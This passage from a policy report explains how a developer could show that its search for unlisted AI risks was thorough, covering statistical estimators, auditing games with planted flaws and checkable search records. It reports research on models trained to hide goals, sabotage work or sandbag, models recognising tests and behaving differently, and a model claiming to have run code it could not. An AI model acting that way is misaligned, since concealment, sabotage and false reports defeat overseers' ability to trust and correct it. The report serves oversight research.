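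The method of Angell and colleagues requires access to the model's weights, which a developer has and an outside auditor may not. Other methods have fewer requirements. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) samples only from the original model, and shifts effort towards unfinished answers that seem to be heading for a failure. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) uses only prompts and responses to estimate how often GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 produce runaway, wastefully long answers, sometimes with as few as 200 evaluations. But it draws the prompts from an artificial distribution, and it cautions against reading the results as rates in real use.

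*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) instead trains the agent itself so that forecasts of its rare failures become more accurate. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) proposes checks that researchers should commit to before extrapolating, such as whether the result stays the same when they change the cut-off for an extreme value. A developer that extrapolates from 1,000 prompts to a billion should expect to be asked about such checks. Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts over no more than a thousandfold increase, and they did not study what happens when users' prompts differ from the test prompts.

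All of this work starts from a behaviour that somebody has already named and can score, so it can help a developer judge a candidate risk but not come up with one. Suppose that one of Larkfield's 25 candidates is that the model will urge lonely users to stop seeing their friends. Larkfield could estimate how likely that is instead of arguing about it, and an official could check the estimate. That should increase the chance that Larkfield accepts a real risk once a team has proposed it, but it doesn't change the chance that a team thinks of the risk in the first place.

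### Estimating what nobody has seen yet

Statisticians have methods for estimating how many things a search has missed, which they developed for problems such as counting species. All of these methods use the rare things the search found as evidence about what it missed.

The Good-Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953, gives the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind. Suppose Larkfield runs 2,000 sessions, sorts them by the kind of behaviour the model showed, and finds 30 kinds that appeared exactly once. The estimate is 30/2,000, or about a 1.5% chance that the next session will show a new kind. This works because any of the 2,000 sessions could have come last. The last session would have shown a new kind only if its kind appeared in no other session, which is true of 30 of the 2,000. The next session is in much the same position.

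*Besting Good–Turing* (2025) describes earlier work proving that the estimator does almost as well as a method given information about the true probabilities, although the estimator can still be improved.

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied these ideas to software testing. A fuzzer is a program that feeds huge numbers of random inputs to a piece of software to try to crash it. Böhme ran one for a week on a widely used image library and got no crashes, but the fuzzer also recorded the path that each input took through the code. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had appeared exactly once, which gives a chance of about 7 in a million that the next input would take a new path. After 24 hours, that chance was below 1 in a million. An input that exposed a first crash would have to take a new path, so the chance of a new path is an upper limit on the chance that the next input crashes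 the library.

Böhme could draw a conclusion about crashes without seeing any because the fuzzer had recorded thousands of harmless paths. A log containing only "no crashes" would have provided no data for the formula.

Related formulas estimate the total number of kinds from how many appeared once and how many appeared twice. After 12 hours, the fuzzer had found 4,944 paths, and the estimated total was about 6,370. By the end of the week, it had found 5,392, and the estimated total had dropped to 5,408. If the later estimate is right, the earlier one was almost a fifth too high, even though it was based on more than 60 million inputs. Larkfield has far less data and should expect larger errors.

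Larkfield would also be tempted to keep testing until the estimate looked good and then stop. That invalidates an ordinary statistical guarantee, because someone who checks often enough will eventually see a good number by luck. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) solves this with an imaginary gambler who keeps betting that the chance of a new kind of failure has already fallen below some limit, such as 10%. The gambler earns a little money after each session without a new failure and loses some after each new failure. While the true chance is above the limit, the odds are against the gambler, who has at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying the stake by 20. Once the money reaches that level, a developer can stop testing, however often it has checked.

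Li and colleagues tried the method on records of about 5,000 real sessions with AI coding agents, in which they had found 538 kinds of failure. On average, it took about 3,000 sessions to certify that the chance of a new kind was below 10%. When they let an AI model label some of the sessions, they had to check only about 900 carefully, but they needed almost 9,000 in total. A 10% limit might be tolerable for minor coding errors, but for a serious unlisted risk a developer would want a limit thousands of times lower, which would take correspondingly more testing.

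Besides sessions, Larkfield's search included lists of candidates that its teams produced by thinking and reading. Capture-recapture can estimate what is missing from such lists. Biologists use it to count the fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them, put them back, and see what share of a second catch has marks. Team A raised 20 candidates and Team B raised 15, with ten in common, so Team B found half of Team A's candidates. If it also found half of everything there was to find, its 15 candidates imply a total of 30 (20 × 15 / 10). The teams raised 25 different candidates between them, so by this estimate they missed about five.

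With numbers this small, the estimate is very rough. If the teams had shared 12 candidates instead of ten, the estimate would be 25 in total, with two missed. If they had shared eight, it would be between 37 and 38, with more than ten missed. The five missing candidates may also be harmless, as Larkfield believes the other 25 are. But even if Larkfield is right about those 25, and the missing ones are no worse on average, the data are still compatible with about 11% of candidates being serious. At that rate, there would be a 45% chance that at least one of the five is serious. The missing ones may well be worse than average, because they were harder to think of.

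Both methods require some finds, but these don't have to be dangerous. Larkfield can use its 25 dismissed candidates as Böhme used harmless paths, provided it kept them and noted which team raised each one. If it had filed two blank lists, the capture-recapture estimate would be zero times zero divided by zero, which is undefined. The Good-Turing result would be worse, because a log with no recorded behaviours gives an estimate of exactly 0%, which looks like perfect safety.

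### Where the methods break down

Capture-recapture assumes that the two teams search independently, but real searchers tend to look in the same places. *STAR* (2024), on red teaming (deliberate attacks on a model to find its faults), reports that testers with open-ended instructions can drift towards familiar or easily exploited weaknesses, and that their attacks often reflect their own limited experience. If both of Larkfield's teams consist of security engineers, they will both think of fraud but may both miss grief. If there are 20 more candidates that no security engineer would raise, the true total is 50, but the formula still gives 30.

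Shared blind spots also weaken the case for a second team. If each team has a 50% chance of finding a real risk and they work independently, together they have a 75% chance, and an empty result lowers the official's probability that there is a real risk from 20% to about 6%. If they have exactly the same blind spots, the second team adds nothing and the probability stays at 11%, the same as after one team's empty search. Larkfield could even benefit if the teams were wrongly treated as independent. If someone showed Team A's list to Team B, and all 15 of Team B's candidates matched it, the estimated total would be 20 and the estimated number missed would be zero. Deliberately sending the teams to different areas reduces the overlap and makes the estimate too high, which is the safer mistake.

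Someone also has to decide which findings count as the same candidate. "Emotional dependence" and "users who stop seeing friends" could be one candidate or two. If Larkfield merges them, the overlap between its teams may go up and the estimated number missed may go down, even though nobody has searched any harder. Good-Turing has the same weakness, since broader categories leave fewer kinds that appear only once. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026), which applies the estimate to machine-learning systems, treats the choice of categories as a key step in its own right. An official should therefore ask whether Larkfield fixed its categories before it saw the results.

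The rule of three and Good-Turing both assume that test sessions resemble real use, which is hard to achieve even for OpenAI, which can draw on its users' own conversations. For calculator hacking in GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later measured 35.2, about 21 times the predicted rate. Most of the error came from differences between the simulated environment and the real product rather than from changes in what users asked. Li and colleagues' method can correct for a mismatch, but only if the developer knows how the tests differ from real use. For a new model, the developer often won't know, because people will attempt things they never tried with the old one.

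Testers also can't count a behaviour they don't recognise. Larkfield's 2,000 sessions might include 50 early signs of an unhealthy attachment that its grading software classifies as friendly conversation. The count would be zero and the bound would look excellent. OpenAI's tests missed the sycophancy of the GPT-4o update in a similar way. Li and colleagues allow for an unreliable AI labeller, but only if every real failure has some chance of reaching a reliable check.

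Other harms never appear in a session. Concentration of power, one of the Code's examples, would come from what many people and companies do with a model over the years. Session testing has a zero detection rate for such a risk, so a million clean sessions would leave the official's estimate at 20%. The arithmetic also leaves out severity. A 1.5% chance of a new kind of behaviour covers both new ways of being rude and new ways of causing mass casualties. Li and colleagues acknowledge that no method based on sampling can put an upper limit on the expected damage if an event too rare to appear in the sample could do unlimited harm.

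Finally, a model may behave differently when it can tell it is being tested. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts of its own behaviour into tests and real conversations. It labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each type of traditional test as tests, compared with about 5% of those from real use. Recognising a test when asked doesn't mean the model acts on that knowledge, but in tests designed to reveal misaligned behaviour, its written reasoning mentioned the oversight process in 62% to 76% of samples, compared with 0.12% in real use.

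A model that recognises tests could greatly weaken the bound given by the rule of three. Suppose a model misbehaves only when it believes that nobody is testing it, and it recognises 99% of Larkfield's 3,000 sessions as tests. Only the other 30 sessions could then reveal the misbehaviour, so the upper bound rises from 0.1% to about 10%. Simulated launches seem to help a good deal. In OpenAI's, all three measures of whether the model suspected a test were within a factor of 2.6 of their level in real use. Larkfield can therefore make its 3,000 sessions more informative by building them from real users' conversations, if it has any that it may use.

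## Experiments that test a search with planted problems

A developer can estimate its searchers' detection rate by planting flaws where they will look, without telling them, and measuring the share they find. That share is an estimate at least for problems of the same kind. In published experiments on AI models, it has ranged from almost zero to 100%, depending on the flaw, the searchers and their tools.

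### How planting works

One team creates a flaw in a system, confirms that it is there and writes down what it is. A second team examines the system without knowing the answer. Someone then decides whether the second team's report matches the first team's note. When the system is an AI model, researchers call this an auditing game.

The idea comes from software testing. According to *Software Quality*, Harlan Mills of IBM developed "error seeding", in which programmers add faults on purpose to estimate how many real ones a program contains. *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy* gives an example in which a team seeds 100 faults, and the testers find 73 of them along with 219 real ones. If the testers are equally good at finding both kinds, the 219 are 73% of the real faults, so the program started with about 300 real faults and about 81 remain.

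That formula is no use when a search finds no real faults, because zero divided by 73% is still zero. But an official can use the 73% as the detection rate in the Bayesian formula.

Searchers who report everything they can think of will match every planted problem, so the organisers have to limit the number of guesses or mix in clean systems and count the false alarms. Even a vague hint about what to look for can also inflate the result. *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* (2025), an essay by a member of Anthropic's alignment team, argues that almost all the work in an audit goes into forming the right hypothesis, and that confirming it is relatively easy. The fairest test would plant a problem in an ordinary search without telling the searchers, but in most of the AI experiments so far they knew that someone might have planted something.

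### A model with a hidden goal

Much of the later work builds on *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues. Developers often train a model using a reward model, a second model that scores answers in place of human raters. Reward models have biases, so they sometimes give high scores to answers that people would not like. The researchers trained a model to pursue high scores from reward models, including by exploiting their biases, and to keep this goal secret. Four teams searched the model without knowing its goal, and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (2026), by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues.

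Other researchers have since rebuilt the model on Llama 3.3 70B, whose weights are public. According to *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the replica was trained on synthetic documents and demonstrations of the behaviour, and was also trained not to disclose its goal. It has 52 known behaviours that exploit reward models' biases, all serving that one goal.

When Anthropic later gave AI agents the same task, the keys to winning were interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal activity, and semantic search, which let the agents search the training data by meaning. Semantic search was valuable partly because the researchers had trained the model on documents that more or less state its goal, so an auditor who found one would understand most of the case at once. The training data would not contain such documents if the goal had emerged by accident.

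*Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* acknowledges this weakness, and adds that so much unusual training left the model less coherent than any model a company would release. The model is a demanding test in other ways, because it can state its goal but withholds it, and some of its bad behaviour arose without direct training.

Three of the four teams found the flaw, a detection rate of 75%, but with so few teams the 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 99%. All four teams were also looking for the same flaw. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) reports that its own game, with one team of searchers and ten models, was too small to estimate a detection rate.

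### Repeating the search with AI agents

People can play each game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but an AI agent can start afresh as often as the researchers like. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes three agents for different parts of an audit.

The first agent investigates a single model in depth. It found the hidden goal in 13% of attempts under realistic conditions, and often fixated on an early idea. Running many copies in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%. Four copies would have been enough for that if the attempts had been independent and someone could always have recognised the right answer. So the copies probably missed the same things, as two teams of security engineers at Larkfield would, or the right answer was overlooked among the wrong ones when the findings were pooled.

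The second agent writes tests for a behaviour that a researcher has already named. In 88% of runs, its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it, and it failed mostly on a few subtle or rare behaviours.

The third agent comes closest to a search for unlisted risks, because nobody tells it which behaviour to look for. It holds hundreds of probing conversations with a model at once. It found seven of ten planted behaviours, but only by producing many possibly worrying transcripts that a person then had to read. This reading is easy to overlook when comparing detection rates, and a company short of reviewers might not do it in a real search.

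### How much depends on the flaw and the tools

Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench, a benchmark of 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. For example, some models flatter every user, while others invent citations or quietly favour Russia's geopolitical interests. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, with invented documents about the model or with sample conversations that demonstrated it. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess.

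The searcher was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model; newer models are more capable. It made 16 attempts on each model with each set of tools. Each attempt ended with ten guesses and counted as a success if any of them was right. This is generous because a real searcher would still have to work out which guesses to believe.

With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It uses a helper model to write many fragments of plain text, which the target model continues outside the usual chat format, where it may reveal things it hides when acting as an assistant. Without the helper, the tool did no better than chat, partly because the agent never tried it in two thirds of the attempts. A tool that pushed the target towards honesty cut the success rate to 22.3%. The target often confessed to faults it didn't have, and the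 agent then investigated them.

The results for single behaviours varied far more than these averages suggest:

| Planted behaviour | Successes with chat alone | Successes with an added tool |
|---|---|---|
| Withholds information from users who might harm animals | 60 of 64 | 37 of 64 with reports from Petri, an automated tester |
| Defers to users who are wrong | 17 of 64 | 41 of 64 with Petri's reports |
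| Doubts AI regulation when discussing specific laws (one version of the model) | 1 of 16 | 8 of 16 with sparse autoencoders, which break internal activity into recognisable concepts; 15 of 16 with the best text-completion tool |

Petri's reports helped the agent with one behaviour. They hurt with another because the agent relied on them too much and explored less on its own. The agent also mistook one model's behaviour for sycophancy, although the reports correctly described the model growing drastically more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. In Larkfield's search record, a mistake like this would appear as a candidate that somebody raised but filed under the wrong heading.

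The planting method affected the agent's success rate about as much as the choice of tools did. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of attempts on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. It succeeded in 22.2% of attempts on models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger training. Both groups had the same 14 behaviours. A developer that made its own test problems could therefore more than double its apparent detection rate by choosing a planting method that makes them easier to find.

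Searchers' tools are improving. Shenoy and colleagues trained a small add-on that makes a model describe its own learned behaviours, using hundreds of models whose behaviours the researchers already knew. With this add-on, an agent succeeded on 59% of AuditBench attempts, compared with 53% for the next-best tool they tested. The 59% is not directly comparable with the 58% above because the revised AuditBench figures are somewhat different. On the replica of the model with the hidden goal, the add-on revealed 16 of the 52 behaviours but never the goal behind them. That search would score 31% if judged by the behaviours it found, but zero if judged by whether it found their cause.

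Flaws can be even harder to find when an expert plants them in a whole research project. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026), human auditors fully identified a planted flaw in 17% of the cases where they could have. Nearly half of the flaws (48%) were not even partly identified by any of the 25 auditors. The best AI model fully identified 32% of the flaws.

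### A test of a company's own audit

Most of these experiments measure tools. A regulator would learn more from a test of the search a company carries out before a release, and Anthropic has published such a test. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work, for instance by deleting data or breaking code, but did not train them to hide the sabotage. They used two harmless versions as controls.

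The team then ran a lighter version of the company's usual audit. An automated agent produced about 2,100 transcripts, and a researcher who plays a similar role in the real audits had two hours to judge all five models. He classified all five correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for each of the three saboteurs and below 50% for each of the controls.

The agent working alone would have caught only one of the three. It almost always flagged the sabotage by the other two in its notes on individual transcripts, but it left this out of its overall report, and the average scores did not show it either. An official who read only the report would have missed the sabotage by those two. The researcher found the evidence by reading the highest-scoring transcripts himself.

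The result is encouraging for detecting obvious sabotage, and the controls make it more convincing than the count of finds alone. But three finds out of three are compatible with a detection rate as low as 29%. The saboteurs were also easier to catch because they misbehaved in some coding work unrelated to Anthropic. Treutlein and colleagues expect sabotage to be much harder to detect if it looks like accidental mistakes, or if the model behaves well whenever it detects a possible audit.

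### Several teams, one chemical plant

Safety engineers have also tested their searches by having several teams examine the same industrial facility and comparing the results. The comparison can show how much the results depend on which team searched. It does not give a detection rate, because no problems are planted and there is therefore no known list of problems to check the results against.

In the European ASSURANCE project, seven teams separately analysed the risks of one ammonia storage facility (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002). The teams had the same data about the plant but used different methods, tools and assumptions, according to *EU Advances in identifying sources of uncertainty in risk analyses*. The organisers compared the analyses phase by phase, starting with hazard identification, to see where disagreements began.

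The disagreements began in that first phase. Some teams took a probabilistic approach, which weighs how likely each accident is, while others took a deterministic one, which concentrates on an accident's consequences. Lauridsen and colleagues report that the two approaches could produce completely different rankings of the hazardous scenarios. Teams that have thought of the same hazards can still disagree about which deserve attention. For Larkfield, the equivalent would be two groups of managers who read the same 25 candidates and disagree about which to dismiss.

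An ammonia store is fairly easy to analyse because the site has a clear boundary, the substance is well understood, and the analysts can see the pipes. If the choice of method can change how the hazards are ranked even there, an official should be wary of relying on a single team's judgement about a new AI model.

Agreement would not show that the search was reliable, since seven teams can all miss the same risk. The method is most useful for showing that a search was unreliable and finding out why. *Benchmark Exercise on Risk Assessment Methods* describes a later project that applied the same approach to hydrogen. Nine partners analysed an imaginary refuelling station, partly to find gaps in the knowledge behind their estimates.

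### Larkfield plants twelve problems

Larkfield has searched its model for unlisted risks and found none, and it wants to know how strongly that result suggests there are none. It hires outsiders to make 12 altered copies of the model, each with one serious flaw, and adds a few unaltered copies as controls. Its two teams search all the copies and find nine of the 12 flaws, a detection rate of 75%.

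Because the sample is only twelve, the 95% interval for the true detection rate is wide, from roughly 43% to 95%. If the official initially puts the chance of a serious unlisted risk at 20%, Larkfield's empty search lowers it to about 6%, with a range of about 1% to 12% across the interval.

| Planted problems found | Detection rate (95% interval) | Chance of a risk after an empty search, starting from 20% |
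|---|---|---|
| 9 of 12 | 75% (43% to 95%) | 6% (1% to 12%) |
| 12 of 12 | 100% (74% to 100%) | 0% (0% to 6%) |
| 90 of 120 | 75% (66% to 82%) | 6% (4% to 8%) |

Even if the teams found all 12 planted problems, the chance that the risk is there could still be 6%. Larkfield could narrow the range by using 120 problems, but making each altered copy takes skilled work, and searching it takes more. At ten weeks each, even twelve copies would take the teams more than two years. They would have to search each copy much faster than they searched the real model, and the 75% would then apply to the faster search.

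Planting problems can also expose a blind spot that both teams share, which capture-recapture can't do. If an outsider plants a flaw that harms grieving users, two teams of security engineers may both miss it, which would lower the score.

The 75% also averages over different kinds of flaw. Suppose the teams found all eight planted flaws that show up within a single conversation, but only one of the four that emerge over weeks of use. The estimated detection rate for a slow harm is then 25%, so a search that finds none lowers the official's 20% only to about 16%. Because only four slow flaws were planted, the interval around that 25% runs from about 1% to 81%. Larkfield should report results by kind of flaw, even though the separate figures will look much less impressive than the total.

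The planted flaws should then go through the rest of the process, including review by managers who don't know which candidates are planted. If the managers accept only six of the nine, the detection rate for the whole search is 50%, and an empty result leaves the official's estimate at 11%. A company that tested only its searchers would miss this drop in the detection rate, and Anthropic's experience with the automated report suggests the drop can be large.

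Larkfield also needs to check that the planted flaws are present. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) did this in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* before they used AuditBench models in their experiments. They set criteria in advance for how clearly a model had to show its planted behaviour, and used seven models that met them. If two of Larkfield's 12 flaws were never present, its teams' score should be nine out of ten rather than nine out of 12.

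### Whether planted problems resemble real ones

The main objection to planted problems, and a serious one, is that people can plant only what they can imagine, while a search for unlisted risks is meant to find what nobody has imagined yet. If the planters and the searchers went to the same conferences and read the same papers, the 75% may mostly measure how well two similar groups can guess each other's ideas.

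A detection rate measured on planted problems could be too low or too high for real ones. In software, Andrews, Briand and Labiche (2005) found that faults planted by hand seemed harder to detect than real ones, while faults that a program generated by making small changes to the code resembled real ones. A detection rate based on hand-planted faults would then be too low. With AI models, the rate may instead be too high. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow training of the kind they used changes a small and readable part of a model, which may make planted behaviours easier to find than ones that emerge more diffusely. So an official can't correct Larkfield's 75% by a standard factor.

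Larkfield can reduce the problem by choosing planters whose backgrounds differ from the searchers'. A clinical psychologist, a fraud investigator and a labour economist would probably share fewer blind spots with a team of security engineers than another security engineer would. Outsiders also have less reason to plant easy problems, and the AuditBench results show how much scope planters have to do so.

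Varying the flaws and how they are planted also helps, because a tool can do well on one kind of test model and badly on another. On the hardest group of AuditBench models, no tool improved on plain chat by more than about two percentage points. Larkfield would misjudge its abilities if it had practised only on the easy group.

A set of planted problems also becomes less useful with reuse. Once searchers know the answers, they can't usefully search the same models again, and a team that keeps adjusting its methods to one set will get better at that particular set. Anthropic used the hidden-goal game both to develop its investigator agent and to test it, and warned that the results might be unrepresentative for that reason. A developer that repeats its search every six months would need a supply of new problems, with some kept back until the day of the test.

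Another reply is to use flaws that nobody planted. *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* suggests testing searchers on models that companies have already released and checking whether they find the problems that users later discovered. One of its examples is the sycophantic version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew. But every competent searcher now knows about sycophancy and would look for it first.

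Kane and colleagues did test their method on natural flaws. They retrain a small part of a model on examples of a suspected behaviour, expecting a model that already has the behaviour to pick it up faster. An earlier search had found that one open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, sometimes claims to have run code when it can't run any. With only 5% of the adjustable parameters trained, the model reached 64% of the level that full retraining produced for this behaviour. For two behaviours that the earlier search had looked for and not found, it reached 0%. An auditor can use the method without knowing what triggers a behaviour, but someone still has to suspect the behaviour first.

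AuditBench also contained a real flaw that nobody had planted, and a search for unexpected behaviour found it. In the first version of the benchmark, some models would finish their answer and then write the user's next message. The researchers scanned 11,060 transcripts for anything they had not planted and found this behaviour in about 20% of them. They traced it to faulty training data, corrected the data and retrained the models. However, the flaw was frequent and easy to see, and the researchers could not reliably reproduce any of the scan's other finds.

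These replies make a planted test fairer, but the set still can't include a risk that no one can imagine. A poor result is therefore stronger evidence about such risks than a good one. If Larkfield's teams had found three of the 12 planted flaws, an official could reasonably conclude that they would do no better with stranger problems. Their actual result, nine of 12, is a good sign that they can find the kinds of flaw in the set, but a weaker sign that they can find anything else.

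### Flaws in a model and harms in society

The auditing games all concern model behaviour, which is only part of what a search for unlisted risks should cover, and sometimes only the first step. One AuditBench behaviour is a hidden tendency to make users emotionally attached, which the agent reliably found through ordinary chat. Larkfield would learn from this finding that its model encourages attachment, but not how many lonely users would stop seeing their friends or how badly that would affect them, so a manager could accept the finding and still dismiss the risk.

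Other risks don't depend on a flaw in the model. A model might contribute to a concentration of power by doing exactly what its customers ask and doing it well. Researchers can't plant this risk in a copy of the model, because there would be nothing to change.

Larkfield could instead plant invented complaints in the material its teams read, pointing to a harm that builds up over months, and see whether anyone notices and reports it. Or a regulator could copy the hydrogen exercise, giving several developers the same description of an imaginary AI product and comparing the social harms they list. The planted complaints would test whether people notice a harm that has already left traces, and the shared exercise would show how far the developers agree. Neither would yield a detection rate for social harms that have left no traces yet, so even an official who accepts Larkfield's 75% for flaws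 in its model would have to guess the rate for those harms.

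## What a checkable search record contains and what developers have published

If Larkfield reports that it found no unlisted risks, an official needs a search record to see how its two teams searched. A search record is the set of documents that show how a developer planned, carried out and ended its search, including what it dismissed and why. The Code lets the developer decide most of what the record contains. Researchers in medicine and engineering have had much longer to work out what makes a search checkable, and Larkfield could borrow a good deal from them. The leading AI companies publish far less about their searches than researchers in those fields do.

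### Borrowing from medicine and engineering

Medical researchers often review every published study on a question, such as whether a drug works. Readers need to know that the review didn't miss many of them. *PRISMA-S* (Rethlefsen, Kirtley and colleagues, 2021) is a 16-item checklist for reporting these searches. Reviewers who follow it name every database, copy in the search terms exactly as they ran them, and give the date of the last search and the number of records from each source. Others can then rerun the search and check whether they find the same studies.

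A search for unlisted risks is only partly repeatable. An auditor could rerun Larkfield's web searches, and could rerun its test sessions if Larkfield kept the version of the model it tested. Nobody can rerun a brainstorming meeting, because the people in it now know what they said, so notes taken at the time are the only evidence of it. PRISMA-S is also only a guide to reporting, so a reviewer could follow all 16 items and still describe a poor search.

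Engineers commonly keep a risk register, a list of the risks they have identified. Ziosi and colleagues recommend that a register also document the scope, assumptions and methods of the search, and each change between versions, so that an auditor can trace how a risk got onto the list. The same information would help an auditor find out why a risk is missing.

The official also needs to know how Larkfield gets from these facts to its conclusion. Engineers explain this in a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system poses an acceptable risk. According to Stelling and colleagues, safety cases for advanced AI typically argue that a model lacks a dangerous capability, that safeguards would prevent harm, or that the model is unlikely to attempt harm. All three arguments work best when the specific danger has been named.

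A safety case for a search that found nothing would have to argue that Larkfield would probably have found a serious unlisted risk if there had been one. That argument would depend on smaller claims, such as that the teams covered the right fields, that they found 75% of the planted problems, and that each dismissal was sound. A reader could then challenge the weakest claim. Larkfield's planted problems were all flaws in the model, so its case would visibly lack evidence on harms in society.

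### What each entry lets an outsider check

The record starts with a plan that Larkfield fixes before either team begins. The plan sets out the scope, the methods, how the teams will group similar candidates, and when they will stop. Without it, an official can't tell whether Larkfield had always planned to stop after ten weeks or stopped because it found little in week ten. A date that Larkfield typed itself is weak evidence of when the plan was written, so Larkfield should send its auditor a copy on the day managers sign it. Larkfield may have good reasons to change the plan later, but it should keep the old version with a note explaining the change.

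If the plan lists the settings the search covers, an outsider can see which ones are missing. This is particularly important because many companies' frameworks focus on what a model can do and how it tends to behave, and Ziosi and colleagues note that they pay less systematic attention to the settings in which people will use it. Larkfield, for example, could examine its model thoroughly in a chat window and never consider a thousand copies working together.

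For each source, such as an incident database or a file of customer complaints, the record needs the search terms and the date when someone last checked. An outsider can then repeat the search and tell whether a risk was missed through carelessness or bad luck. If Larkfield last checked the literature in May, its teams should have found a study of a new harm published in February, but could not have found one published in June.

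The entry on people lists each person's expertise and team, and states whether the teams saw each other's lists before filing their own. An outsider needs this to judge whether the teams shared blind spots and whether an estimate based on the overlap between their lists is valid. It is also worth recording whether anyone's bonus depended on the launch date.

Model versions matter because developers keep changing a model until shortly before release. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which the non-profit AI evaluator METR wrote for a hypothetical developer, includes lighter tests after each phase of later training and before a model gets new tools. If Larkfield added long-term memory in week eight, the sessions from the first seven weeks would be weak evidence about any harm that depends on memory. The searchers' access also matters, because a team with only a chat window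 can't examine the model's internal activity or, in many cases, its full reasoning.

Hours and computing power are crude measures of a search, but an outsider can check them against payroll and billing records, which exist for other reasons and are harder to invent afterwards. The outsider can also compare them with what the company devoted to listed risks. If Larkfield spent 40,000 hours testing for biological weapons and 60 hours looking for unlisted risks, an official could reasonably ask why.

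The most useful entry in a search record is the list of candidate risks, with the reason for each dismissal, the evidence behind it and the name of the person who decided. The list also provides data for estimating how many candidates the teams missed. The August 2025 version of METR's example has the developer publish the risks it considered and its reasons for including or excluding each one.

Cohere, a Canadian developer, has published something close to such an entry. In its framework, it rejects radiological and nuclear risks, and risks from models that act autonomously or copy themselves. Stelling and colleagues quote its reason, which is that studies of how likely these capabilities are to arise and cause harm are still limited in their methods. Because Cohere named these risks and gave its reason for rejecting them, a critic can challenge the decision by arguing that weak studies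 justify more research, not dropping the risk. The Code's precautionary principle would support that argument.

An official can use recorded dissent to decide what to review first. If one searcher out of nine objected to a dismissal, examining that objection is probably a better use of the official's time than reading the other 24 files. If no dissent is recorded, the searchers may have agreed or may have kept quiet. METR's example includes regular anonymous surveys of how comfortable staff feel about raising concerns, and the results would help an outsider judge which is more likely.

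A stopping rule prevents Larkfield from searching only until the results look good. The rule could require the teams to continue while they are still finding new candidates at a high rate. In the list of known gaps, Larkfield admits what its search left out. An outsider can use the list to choose where to search next, and should be suspicious if it is blank, since every search leaves something out.

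Finally, the record needs a list of events that would reopen the search. METR's example lists events that would require a new assessment, including new tools, a change in how people use the model, a serious incident or near miss, and evidence that the tests don't match real use. Each event needs someone responsible for watching for it. Larkfield can't reliably keep a promise to reopen the search when customer complaints rise if nobody there has the job of reading them.

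### Larkfield's record

Larkfield searched from 2 March to 8 May. A short version of its record might look like this:

| Entry | Larkfield's record |
|---|---|
| Plan | Signed on 23 February and sent to the auditor that day. Changed once, on 30 March, to add voice conversations |
| Sources | 14, including two incident databases and complaints about the previous model. Search terms attached; last checked on 6 May |
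| People | Team A: four security engineers and an economist. Team B: two machine-learning engineers, a clinical psychologist and a fraud investigator. Neither team saw the other's list before 4 May |
| Model and access | Three versions, each with and without safeguards. Long-term memory available only from week eight |
| Effort | 3,100 staff hours and 3,000 test sessions |
| Candidates | 25: ten from both teams, ten from Team A only and five from Team B only. All dismissed |
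| Stopping rule | Stop on 8 May unless the last two weeks produce more than two new candidates. They produced one |
| Known gaps | No test lasted longer than two weeks. No searcher had worked with children |
| Reopening | Any serious incident, or any event named in a candidate's file. The head of safety checks monthly |

The files on two of the dismissed candidates might read as follows:

| | Candidate 7: lonely users withdraw from friends | Candidate 19: rival sellers' agents keep prices high |
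|---|---|---|
| Raised by | Both teams, in week two | Team A's economist, in week six |
| Evidence | 400 sessions with simulated lonely users. The model never discouraged them from seeing friends | 60 simulated markets. Prices stayed above the competitive level in nine |
| Reason for dismissal | Weaker models already cause this harm, so it is not specific to the most advanced capabilities | Customers must approve every price change, which slows the agents' reactions to each other |
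| Decided by | Head of policy, 6 May | Head of product, 7 May |
| Dissent | The psychologist: long-term memory may make this model worse than weaker ones | None |
| Reopen if | Larkfield turns memory on by default, or complaints about dependence double | Agents can change prices without approval |

An official could find a problem with Candidate 7 in a few minutes. The reason for dismissal is a comparison with weaker models, but the evidence only concerns how often this model gives bad advice, and the file contains no such comparison. The psychologist's objection points to the comparison that Larkfield should have made. The evidence is also thin, because 400 clean sessions exclude only rates above about 0.75% (by the rule of three), and no test lasted long enough to show a harm that builds over months.

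The dismissal of Candidate 19 is better, although an official might prefer someone other than the head of product to have made it. The reason given depends on a fact about the product that anyone with an account can check. If Larkfield drops the approval step in September, the reason no longer applies, and even a new employee could easily see that from the file.

By contrast, an official who read only the sentence "Larkfield followed a structured process and identified no further systemic risks" in the Model Report would know nothing about memory, approval steps or the psychologist. The sentence could be true, but to test it the official would have to request everything in the two tables, and by then Larkfield might be reconstructing the answers from memory.

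### What developers say about searching beyond their lists

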